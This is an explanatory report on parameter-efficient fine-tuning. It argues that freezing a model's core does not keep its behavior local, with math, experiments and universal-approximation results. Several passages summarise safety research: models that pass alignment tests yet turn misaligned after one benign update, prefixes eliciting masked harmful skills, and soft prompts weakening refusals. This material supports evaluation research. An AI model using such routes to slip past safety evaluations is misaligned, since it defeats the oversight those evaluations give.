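# Parameter locality and behavioral locality: what a frozen core guarantees about a model's outputs

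## Local in the weights, local in behavior: definitions and a first example

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of writing. To adapt the model to a new job, someone can resume training on all of those weights, which is called full fine-tuning. A less expensive method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small addition, such as a few vectors placed before the text, a low-rank matrix added to an existing one, or sometimes only a dozen numbers. The fixed weights are the frozen core, and the trained addition is the update.

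An update of this kind has parameter locality, meaning that it is confined to a specific part of the weights. An update has behavioral locality if the updated model gives the same outputs as the original on every input outside an intended set, called the update's scope. Parameter locality does not imply behavioral locality. Even when 99.99% of a model's numbers are untouched, its outputs can change on many inputs, and adding a single number can be enough to cause this. Parameter locality does guarantee some things, but they vary with the kind of update.

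### Models that learn after release

The difference mattered less while learning stopped at release. A developer trained a model, froze it, tested it and shipped it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the "freeze" step as easy to miss but essential, because a government institute that tests a model for dangerous capabilities is testing a fixed object, and its findings hold until the next version comes out. Models that learn in use are no longer fixed. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, makes the same point about training methods, many of which assume a single static base model.

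In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues classify such learning by where the system stores what it has learned: in the current conversation, in an external store such as a memory file, or in the parameters. Ideally, they write, evaluators would retest the system after every adaptation step, but this is infeasible when the steps are frequent and differ from user to user.

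Some companies already plan to give each user a different model. Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) describes a business that trains models for individual users and updates them when information changes. Mind Lab's *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026) proposes millions of persistent personal models, each a small adapter on one shared core of up to a trillion parameters or more. Nobody can run a full safety evaluation on a million models, but evaluating one core is manageable. That makes it attractive to evaluate the core, keep it frozen, and confine all later learning to the adapters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists something close to this among its possible remedies, a separation between "stable" components that encode safety behavior and "plastic" ones that learn. It also lists "drift bounds", which limit how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated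 state, and acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

Users receive the outputs of the core plus the update, but evaluators measured only the outputs of the core. *On the Scaling of PEFT* argues that small updates can change behavior out of proportion to their size, because a strong core already contains so much for them to redirect. In its main comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model with 70 million trained parameters closed 20.6% of the gap to a perfect score on a mathematics competition, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model with every parameter trained closed 8.3%. This result is only suggestive because, as Mind Lab acknowledges, the two runs differ in model size as well as method. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* demonstrates models that pass all standard black-box alignment tests but become severely misaligned after one benign update.

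### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the model first replaces every token in the input with its vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

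Attention moves information between positions in the text. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position *i* into a query *qᵢ*, a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. The model compares the query at position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into positive shares, and averages the values accordingly:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

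where *d* is the length of the query vectors. A fourth matrix maps the result back to the width of the model. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The shares *aᵢⱼ* always sum to 1, so anything new that someone puts into the sequence takes its share from what was already there.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (each entry is a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix. The attention and MLP blocks each add their result to their input instead of replacing it. Normalization layers between the blocks rescale the vectors, and many designs also add constants, called bias vectors, after matrix multiplications. Most of a layer's parameters are in the large matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in the standard design.

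After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix and obtains one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit *z*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. Because the probabilities sum to 1, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token.

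### Prompts, prefixes and low-rank adapters

An ordinary prompt changes a model's answers without changing its weights, but it has to be made of real words. Prompt tuning removes that restriction. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few trainable vectors in front of the embedded input and adjusted only those vectors by gradient descent. For an 11-billion-parameter model, a soft prompt of five such vectors contains 20,480 trained numbers. In their experiments, the method performed worse than full fine-tuning on small models and matched it on the largest. The frozen network still computes the same function *F* of its whole input, including the prompt. But with the trained prompt *P* in place, a user's text *x* is mapped to *F*(*P*, *x*), which is a new function of *x*.

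Prefix tuning extends the soft prompt to every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained vectors placed before the input at each attention layer. These vectors contain about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, or some 250,000 for the task of describing a data table in words. Later positions attend to the prefix as if it were extra tokens, so it influences every activation to its right. This gives the trainer more control than a soft prompt at the input alone. However, if the vectors entering a layer stay the same, a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives the user's tokens.

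Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds to the weight matrices themselves. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and train two thin matrices, *A* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *B* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The layer then uses

W′ = W + AB

(They write the product as *BA*; Schulman (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, also writes a scaling constant in front.) The number *r* is the rank. The left factor starts at zero, so the model is identical to the core before training. After training, an operator can merge the product into *W* and run the model with no extra computation, or subtract it to recover the core. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with rank 4 and only the query and value matrices adapted, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Engram calls LoRA the predominant way of customizing models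 in industry.

### What "small" can mean in the weights

These updates are all called small, which can mean that they train few numbers or that they change few of the core's weights. A rank-1 LoRA update to a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 trains only 24,576 numbers. Merging it, however, generally changes all 150,994,944 entries of the matrix, because each entry of the update *AB* is the product of one number from *A* and one from *B*. A soft prompt changes no core weights, and training only the biases changes exactly as many weights as it trains.

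A trainer can also confine an update by position, restricting it to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues did, or to a single layer. This limits only where the change begins, because a change in an early layer feeds into every layer above it, and the last layer contributes to every output.

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A rank-1 update has the form *ab*ᵀ, where *a* and *b* are vectors. For an incoming vector *x*, it adds (*b*·*x*)*a* to the layer's output, so it changes the output for every *x* that isn't exactly perpendicular to *b*. In a space of 12,288 dimensions, the vectors perpendicular to *b* form a subspace of 12,287 dimensions, but a vector that arises in actual use will almost never lie exactly in that subspace unless someone has arranged for it to.

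None of these counts limits how strong an update is. Multiplying *A* by a thousand leaves the number of trained values, the layers and the rank unchanged. Strength is measured by the norm, typically the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A small norm limits how far one layer's output can move for a given input, but later layers may amplify that movement. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports, citing earlier work, that fine-tuning on a single example tends to affect unrelated inputs even when the trainer constrains the distance between the old and new weights.

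### Measuring change in the outputs

The clearest definitions of behavioral locality come from model editing, research on correcting single facts in a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model trained in 2019 that names Theresa May as the British prime minister. A good edit makes the model answer "Boris Johnson", even to an in-scope rewording such as "Who is the UK PM?". It does not change the answers to out-of-scope questions, such as which team Messi plays for.

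Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, score locality as the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the model's prediction stays the same:

locality = average over out-of-scope x of 1{f_new(x) = f_old(x)}

where the bracket counts 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. Their comparison on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that was already old at the time, is now mainly of historical interest for its methods. It remains a good illustration of how loosely the two kinds of locality hang together. CounterFact and ZsRE are two collections of factual edits.

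| Method | What it changes | Core frozen? | Predictions kept, CounterFact | Predictions kept, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Fine-tunes selected layers | No | 1.02% | 37.24% |
| T-Patcher | Adds one neuron per edit in the last layer | Yes | 8.37% | 96.24% |
| IKE | Adds text to the prompt | Yes | 35.57% | 59.21% |
| ROME | Rewrites one MLP matrix | No | 93.61% | 99.19% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites MLP matrices in several layers | No | 97.17% | 99.62% |
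| SERAC | Sends in-scope inputs to a separate model | Yes | 98.89% | 99.90% |

On CounterFact, two of the three methods that kept the core frozen changed most of the unrelated answers, while two methods that overwrote core weights changed very few. The third frozen-core method, SERAC, did well because it uses a classifier that returns the original model's answer whenever an input looks out of scope. That classifier is a gate, a rule that determines for each input whether the update applies.

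T-Patcher's two scores differ so much because the unrelated inputs in CounterFact are the same kind of fact as the edit, while those in ZsRE come from a separate set of ordinary questions. An added neuron that responds to anything resembling the edited fact will score badly on CounterFact and well on ZsRE. A locality score therefore depends on both the update and the test set, and a high score is only as informative as the near misses in the test. Even SERAC's score fell to 39.18% in a harder test that placed the edited case directly before the unrelated question.

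Sampling also limits what a test can show. If a tester draws 1,000 out-of-scope inputs at random and finds no change, the outputs could still change on up to about 0.3% of inputs from that source, at 95% confidence. They could also change on any number of inputs that the source never produces. Showing strict behavioral locality, the same output on *all* inputs outside the scope, requires an argument about how the system is built.

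Agreement between predictions also misses changes that do not alter the top answer. Mitchell and colleagues use a finer measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old distribution *p* and the new distribution *q* over outputs, averaged over unrelated inputs:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ pₜ log(pₜ / qₜ)

The KL divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as *q* assigns less probability to outputs that are likely under *p*. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters.

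Accuracy on other tasks cannot replace either measure. Lester and colleagues argued that freezing the core "prevents the model from modifying its general understanding of language", and they tested this by training on questions about Wikipedia and evaluating on other datasets. The soft prompt beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points on textbook questions and lost to it by 1.8 points on DROP, which is also based on Wikipedia. This is decent evidence that a soft prompt overfits less to its training material. But both results compare two updated models, so they don't measure how often the prompted model answers as the untouched core would.

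### One logit against a lookup table

Suppose an update consists of one trained number, 5, which the model adds to the logit of a single token, say "Yes", before the softmax. Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by e⁵, about 148. A token at 1% has odds of 1 to 99. After the update the odds are 148 to 99, which is a probability of 60%. In general a starting probability *p* becomes

p′ = p·e⁵ / (1 + p(e⁵ − 1))

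and every other token's probability shrinks by the same factor, 1 / (1 + p(e⁵ − 1)), which at a start of 1% is about 0.40.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Does the top token change? | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.5% | Only if no token stood above about 1.5% | 0.014 |
| 1% | 60% | Always | 0.86 |
| 50% | 99.3% | No, "Yes" already led or tied | 1.81 |

This update changes one number at the very end of the network, with a norm of 5. That is about as local in the weights as an update can be, but its effect on behavior is global. The softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so the output distribution changes on every input, and "Yes" becomes the most likely next token wherever its probability was 1%. The last row also shows that the two measures can disagree. The top prediction stays the same, so the agreement score shows no change, while the divergence is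 the largest in the table.

Suppose a lookup table stores 1,000 exact questions and, for each, a full replacement distribution over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The table holds 50 million numbers. When an input matches a stored question word for word, the system returns the stored distribution; otherwise it runs only the core. The combined system therefore differs from the core on at most 1,000 inputs, whatever distributions the table contains, and on only one if the other 999 entries copy what the core would have returned.

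The two examples also differ in expressivity, the range of functions that an update can reach. Varying the single number gives a one-parameter family of functions, and every one except the core itself differs from the core on every input. The table can produce about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different combinations of top answers (50,000 to the power 1,000) to the 1,000 listed questions, but it never changes the output on any other question. A bound on how many functions an update can reach therefore doesn't bound how widely a given one departs from the core, or vice versa. If a theorem showed that some kind of update can approximate any function, both close copies of the core and functions very unlike it would be within reach, and training would determine which one a user gets.

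The one-number update can change the model's outputs, but it preserves the core's ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens other than "Yes". This holds on every input and for any value the number takes in training. If "No" is three times as likely as "Maybe" in the core, it is also three times as likely in the updated model. An evaluator who had checked only that ratio could still rely on the result however much further training changed that number.

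## What a prefix can and cannot change in a given frozen transformer

The one-number update at the end of the previous section preserved the ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens other than "Yes". Similarly, a prefix vector in an attention layer preserves the ratio between the weights a head in that layer gives to any two words of the user's text, so it cannot change which word gets more weight. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) derived this limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and concluded that a prefix can elicit and combine skills the frozen core already has, but may be unable to teach the core a task that needs a new attention pattern.

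The limit covers ordinary prompts too. Every text prompt is a soft prompt made of the embeddings of its words, and every soft prompt corresponds to a prefix made of the vectors that the network would compute at those positions, though the reverse does not hold in either case. So if no prefix of a certain length can produce a behavior from a given core, no soft prompt or text of that length can either. The limit depends on the core, since some specially built networks can compute almost any function with the right prompt.

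### One prefix vector in one attention head

Put a single trained vector *s* in front of the user's text at one attention layer. The head gives *s* a key and a value, as it does for any token, and the value is *W_V s*, where *W_V* is the frozen value matrix. Write *zᵢⱼ* for the score between the query at position *i* and the key at position *j*. Without the prefix, position *j* receives the share aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ). With the prefix at position 0, the numerator stays the same and the denominator gains one term:

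a′ᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / (exp(zᵢ₀) + Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ))

Let *a* be the share that goes to the prefix itself. The user's tokens divide the remaining 1 − *a* among themselves in the old proportions:

a′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a)·aᵢⱼ

The factor 1 − *a* is the same for every *j*, so it cancels from any ratio between two of the user's tokens. If the head's output at this position was *t*, the weighted average of the values, it is now

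t′ = a·W_V s + (1 − a)·t

Suppose a head divides its attention among three tokens as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the prefix takes a share *a* = 0.3. The tokens' shares fall to 0.35, 0.21 and 0.14, but their ratio is still 5 : 3 : 2. If the tokens' values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the old output is (0.7, 0.5). If the prefix's value *W_V s* is (−1, 2), the new output is 0.3·(−1, 2) + 0.7·(0.7, 0.5) = (0.19, 0.95).

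The vector *W_V s* is the same whatever the user writes. The text affects only *a*, through the match between its query and the prefix's key. So the prefix pulls the head's output toward one fixed point, and the text determines how far. Full fine-tuning isn't restricted this way, because it changes the query and key matrices, which can raise or lower the score of each pair of tokens separately. Petrov and colleagues checked both formulas on a head in the first layer of LLaMA, a large language model from Meta. After they rescaled the attention on the user's tokens to sum to 1, it matched the attention without the prefix, and the head's outputs matched the predicted ones.

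Softmax shares are never exactly zero, so the prefix has some effect on how the model processes every input. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each method as a map that starts from the original weights. In this framework, LoRA starts exactly at the original model, while prefix tuning extends the network and does not start there. An operator has to remove the prefix to recover the core's outputs exactly.

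A longer prefix offers more directions, up to one for each vector, but training may not use them. Petrov and colleagues trained a prefix of ten vectors for GPT-2 and found that the first layer divided its attention among them in almost the same way for every input, so the ten vectors acted nearly as one. In the third layer, the shares of attention received by three of the ten varied widely. The researchers suspect a conflict between two requirements, since each vector must attract attention through its key and set the direction of the pull through its value.

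The prefix's pull also weakens as more text follows it. In the example above, the prefix's exponentiated score equals 3/7 of the total for the three tokens. If the user writes 300 tokens with similar scores, the prefix's share falls from 30% to about 0.4%. Lengthening either the prefix or the input reduces the other's share of attention, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, consider this trade-off the main weakness of prefixes in modern models. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives a theorem for text prompts that rests on a similar effect. For two suitably chosen questions, the outputs of any fixed transformer become more and more alike as the prompt grows, so it cannot answer both with small error. Text prompts of polynomial length therefore cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task.

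### How the constraint loosens in the next layer

The ratio is safe only while the vectors entering the layer stay the same, and above the first layer they do not. Petrov and colleagues work out the effect on a second attention layer, leaving out the MLP, the normalization and the direct path around the first layer. Let *tᵢ* be the first layer's old output at position *i*, *αᵢ* the share its prefix takes there, and *μ* = *W_V s* the fixed point. Let *H* be the second layer's query and key matrices combined into one. The core scores positions *i* and *j* by tᵢᵀH tⱼ, apart from a constant factor. With the prefix in the first layer the score becomes

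(1−αᵢ)(1−αⱼ)·tᵢᵀH tⱼ + αᵢ(1−αⱼ)·μᵀH tⱼ + (1−αᵢ)αⱼ·tᵢᵀH μ + αᵢαⱼ·μᵀH μ

The core's own comparison of the two tokens, tᵢᵀH tⱼ, remains at reduced strength. The new quantity μᵀH tⱼ can differ between keys, so the token that the second layer attends to most can now change.

For example, suppose every α is 0.3 and the core gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, which produce attention of 73% and 27%. The prefix multiplies those scores by 0.49, which leaves 0.98 and 0.49. If μᵀH tⱼ is −3 for the first token and 4 for the second, multiplying by 0.21 adds −0.63 and 0.84. The totals are 0.35 and 1.33, so attention becomes 27% and 73%. (The two remaining terms are equal for both tokens here, so they cancel in the softmax.) The prefix in the first layer has reversed which token gets more attention, which a prefix in the second layer could not do.

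In this example, the second token gains 1.47 on the first for every query. Unlike the prefix, full fine-tuning can add a bilinear term tᵢᵀ ΔH tⱼ, which depends on query and key together and can favor the second token for one query and the first for another. A prefix might make the second layer favor large digits in general. But if nothing in *H* compares tokens for equality, the prefix cannot add a rule such as "attend to tokens equal to this one" by this route.

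With MLPs and dozens more layers, the algebra becomes unmanageable. Petrov and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that what a prefix can change in deep networks probably remains limited, because all the components that combine one user token with another are frozen.

### Sorting and counting experiments

The researchers then trained small transformers on tasks simple enough to show which skills each contained. The first, with one layer and one attention head, learned to sort ten digits from 0 to 7 into ascending order and got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When the task was changed to descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while prefix tuning with one vector reached 0%. The core had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix did not change that.

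With that trained prefix vector, the model did not learn the new task, and its accuracy at sorting in ascending order also fell from 91% to 0%, even though every weight that performs the ascending sort was unchanged.

For the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with one layer and four heads on four tasks in equal proportion: sort ascending, sort descending, add 1 to every digit, and add 2. Nothing in the input indicated which task to perform, so the model divided its probability about equally among them. They then trained a one-vector prefix for each task.

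| Prefix trained for | Ascending | Descending | Add 1 | Add 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 24% | 22% |
| Ascending | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Descending | 0% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Add 1 | 0% | 1% | 95% | 0% |
| Add 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 98% |

A fixed pull is enough here because the attention layer seems to work on all four tasks at once and place the results in different parts of its output vector, so the MLP has to select one. Without a prefix, the attention outputs at the last input position had no visible relation to the answer that followed, but with prefixes they formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues infer that the pull selects the task.

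One trained vector thus leaves all four skills in the weights but changes the answer distribution on every input. Before training, each task had a probability of about one in four. With the ascending prefix in place, ascending order has a probability of about 95% on sequences of every kind, and the other three skills are unreachable until someone removes the vector. Petrov and colleagues write that context-based methods "won't lose pretrained skills", which is true of the weights but not of the skills available to someone who can use only the prefixed model.

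A larger model, with 40 layers and the same four training tasks, received prefixes of twelve vectors for two new tasks. The prefix for the first task reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, which combines two known skills. The prefix for the second reached 1% on the double histogram, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). The double histogram is easy enough for a transformer with two layers and two heads to solve exactly, but it requires finding equal tokens and counting them, and the larger model had learned neither from its four training tasks.

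The prefix might also have failed because it had too few trained parameters, so the researchers compared it with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) of the same size. On a four-layer model with the same pretraining, a rank-1 LoRA reached 92% on the double histogram task, while a twelve-vector prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%. This rules out parameter count as the explanation. It does not show that a model must change its attention matrices to learn the task, because the adapter changed only the MLPs and left those matrices frozen, as the prefix did. An adapter in an MLP can also change the inputs to later attention layers.

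A test of memorization gave a similar result. Petrov and colleagues trained a four-layer model to translate 4,921 English words into German, then tried to switch it to Spanish with either a prefix or a LoRA. The prefix, with 67,584 parameters, got 0.18% of the words right, all of them spelled the same in both languages, such as "solar". A rank-4 LoRA with 66,780 parameters got 94.8% right in half the training steps.

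Their further experiments fit the elicit-or-learn distinction less neatly. One task was to keep only the digits that occur at least a given number of times. This task is similar to the double histogram and combines none of the pretraining tasks, yet prefixes of 100 vectors reached about 50% on it in models with 16 and 32 layers. The researchers acknowledge that combining known skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can learn.

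### Prompting as conditioning

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar limit from probability theory, without looking inside attention heads. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict sequences that come from many different sources, or tasks. The predictor with the smallest average error is a Bayesian one. It holds a degree of belief in each task *τ*, updates those beliefs as tokens arrive, and averages the predictions:

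P(next | text) = Σ_τ P(next | text, τ) · P(τ | text)

A well-trained network with fixed weights approximates this predictor, so a text prompt acts as extra evidence. The prompt changes P(τ | text), the probability of each task, but not P(next | text, τ), the prediction under each task.

Prompting can therefore make a rare behavior dominant. Suppose a network gives a behavior a weight of one in a million, and each token of a prompt is twice as probable under that behavior as under everything else. After 20 such tokens the odds are about even, and after 30 they exceed 1,000 to 1 in favor of the behavior. If the weight is exactly zero, no prompt can raise it.

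Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on coin flips, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 flips, each sequence from a coin whose probability of heads was drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after *k* heads in *n* flips. They then looked for a prompt that would make a network predict a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No six-flip text does this exactly, because the ideal predictor gives 1/8 after no heads and 2/8 after one. A long text can come very close, since 100 heads in 500 flips give 101/502, or 0.201, and later flips hardly change that. A soft prompt of six vectors made the network as good as a predictor given the coin's true probability, and it beat the best of all 64 possible six-flip texts.

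Their other target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability, that landed heads 20% or 80% of the time. The ideal predictor's estimates quickly approach one coin's probability. After eight heads in ten flips, it gives heads 80%, while the original network's rule gives 9/12, or 75%. Soft prompts improved the predictions, but no prompt reached ideal performance, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA on the transformer both reached it.

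Text prompts cannot produce the target's two peaks, at 20% and 80% heads. When the network starts with a uniform prior over coin biases, its posterior after any series of flips has a single peak. A prompt with equally many heads and tails puts that peak at 50%, a bias that no coin in the target has.

Genewein and colleagues derive two kinds of target that no prompt may reach:

- mixtures of several tasks, even when pretraining covered each of them, because evidence normally narrows belief to one;
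- single tasks that had no weight in pretraining and need behavior unlike that of any task that did.

Both limits have exceptions. If pretraining contained only two coins, with heads at 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves the probability assigned to each coin unchanged. A prompt can bring a universal predictor, which gives some weight to every computable process, close to any computable target, though the prompt may have to be very long. Genewein and colleagues add that it is hard to tell what counts as substantially new for a frontier model, because nobody has an explicit description of the tasks in its training data.

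The theory only partly covers soft prompts, since a trained vector need not resemble any evidence the network has seen. Soft prompts trained for a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing about coins, brought it close to ideal performance on random coins and made it fairly good on the two-coin mixture. Its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. A soft prompt can therefore succeed without eliciting a learned skill.

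### Evidence from larger models

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained transformers. Wang and colleagues dispute the attention explanation for such models. They trained prefixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat, removed the prefix positions from the final layer's attention, and rescaled the rest. The attention pattern over the real tokens had changed considerably. They show this for only two test inputs, but such changes above the first layer also follow from the derivation. The finding is compatible with the theorem, which covers one layer, but it makes the theorem a poor explanation of why prefixes perform badly in deep models.

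Prefixes perform badly in these tests. With one training example per class, a prefix of 32 vectors scored 21.3% on six-way questions about dates, little better than guessing, while LoRA scored 67.4%. Prefixes also changed the network's internal activations more than LoRA did. On another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues compared activations in the eighteenth layer with those of the core alone, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations. LoRA scored 0.998, a prefix of 16 vectors 0.88, and one of 64 vectors 0.80. The outputs may have changed more or less than these activations did.

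*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results with a prefix. It compresses a long document into trained keys and values placed before the user's text in a frozen Llama model. Because the keys and values are trained directly, attracting attention no longer conflicts with setting a direction. The derivation still holds, with a free vector in place of *W_V s*.

One of their documents was a textbook of Kalamang, a language with very little written material. Petrov and colleagues had predicted that examples in a prompt would likely fail to teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen. With the textbook prefix, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model translated from Kalamang into English. It scored 11 points higher, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, than the same model given the first 130,000 tokens of the book. This counts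 against a strong reading of the prediction. The prefix likely worked because it supplied reference material to a large model that, unlike the toy model that failed at Spanish, had already learned to use such material in its context.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to the documents. Accuracy fell from 54.7% to 54.3% as they enlarged the prefix from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes, and from 54.7% to 45.3% with LoRA over a similar range of sizes. This is the best evidence in this report from a large model that a prefix can preserve unrelated abilities, although individual answers may still have changed.

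That result depended heavily on the training method. A prefix trained only to predict the document's text memorized it almost perfectly but made the model worse at answering varied questions. The successful prefix was trained on synthetic conversations about the document to match the core's output probabilities when the core had the relevant passage in its context. Both methods left the core frozen and trained the same kind of prefix.

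### Could limited expressivity preserve alignment?

Petrov and colleagues suggest that the weakness of prefixes "can be a feature: desirable properties will be maintained". If a prefix cannot teach new skills, it might also be unable to steer a model toward new harmful behavior. They also observe that adversarial prompts already make aligned models misbehave, and infer that current alignment methods mask undesirable skills without removing them.

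This inference greatly narrows the suggested protection, because a prefix that cannot teach a harmful skill is reassuring only if the core lacks that skill. If the skill is present but masked, the prefix only has to select it, and in the four-task experiment one vector selected among tasks with more than 90% success. A model that refuses a harmful request is also selecting, between an answer it could give and a refusal, and nothing in the attention formula prevents a prefix from changing that selection.

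Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, compared how several kinds of small update affect safety. They adapted four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to harmless conversation data and analyzed 235 resulting versions on 330 harmful requests. They used two prompt-based methods, prompt tuning and its variant P-tuning, and two that act inside the layers, LoRA and IA³, which rescales activations with three trained vectors. The prompt-based methods tended to reduce safety and gave more variable results, while LoRA and IA³ mostly preserved or improved it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if low expressivity preserved alignment. IA³ did significantly better than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning.

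The study is inconclusive about prefix tuning, which Taraghi and colleagues left out because their software did not support it on every model. The average change over all versions, a loss of 2.58 points out of 100, was not statistically significant, and the effect varied greatly with the base model. But soft prompts are less expressive than prefixes, and they still weakened refusals in several models when the training data contained nothing harmful.

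Plain text can have broader effects. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, can also arise from examples in a prompt. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in the context produce it in susceptible models when the prompt presents them as behavior to continue. Presenting the same kind of material as evidence to consult does not have the same effect. This fits the Bayesian account well, because a pattern to continue is strong evidence about what kind of text comes next. These experiments used frozen weights and no trained update.

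An evaluator would therefore want to know how easily a masked skill can be elicited. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring this by how many soft-prompt vectors must be trained for the model to reach a chosen level of performance. A harmful skill that appears after one vector would be close to the model's default behavior, and one that needs hundreds would be far from it. The count is a useful warning because it shows how small an update is enough. It is a less reliable measure of what the core has learned, since Genewein and colleagues needed only six vectors to get good predictions from a transformer with random weights.

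## When a prompt alone can make a frozen network compute almost any function

In the sorting experiment above, a trained prefix vector could not make a network that sorts digits in ascending order sort them in descending order. Yet several theorems show that a frozen transformer with the right prompt can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes, a property called universal approximation. These findings are compatible because they concern different networks. Most of the theorems are about transformers whose weights were chosen to make them programmable by prompts. This explanation works less well for a theorem from August 2026, which covers almost every random choice of weights for one very simple kind of network.

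### Networks designed to be programmed

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that map a sequence of vectors to another of the same length, with all entries between 0 and 1. The functions must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most *L* times the distance between their inputs. Given *L*, the input length and a permitted error *ε*, the paper constructs a single transformer that can approximate every such function to within *ε*, using a different soft prompt for each function.

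Wang and colleagues round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions, and give each function its own prompt. The weights encode every function in advance, and the prompt selects which one the transformer applies. If the input and output are each two numbers rounded to steps of 0.1, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions. A prompt of 200 entries with ten possible values each is enough to identify any one of them. The permitted error is an average over all inputs, so the prompted transformer can still be far from its target on a small part of them.

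Later constructions need much smaller networks. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. Their construction for sequence-to-sequence functions needs a depth that grows linearly with sequence length. They had earlier shown that a prefix leaves a head's relative attention to the user's tokens unchanged. This doesn't prevent the approximation when the input is a single vector, because there are no other user tokens to compare, and the input can still change the output by changing how the head's attention is divided among the prefix vectors.

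*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (Nakada, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents a transformer that treats its prompt as a description of a second neural network and emulates that network on the user's input. In one version, a special activation function in the first MLP lets an eight-layer transformer work with far fewer prompt tokens. This version builds on a theorem that a fixed-size network with that activation function can approximate any continuous function to any precision. Because the size is fixed, greater precision requires more digits in the weights, so a short prompt would have to specify them very exactly.

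These results concern continuous functions, while text is discrete. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats discrete functions as programs and proves that prompting is Turing-complete. The proof fixes one finite transformer, its vocabulary, and the rules for encoding inputs and reading answers. For any computable function, there is a prompt with which this transformer computes it on inputs of any length. Although this proof was already available, a 2025 survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, describes prompting for discrete functions as unexplored.

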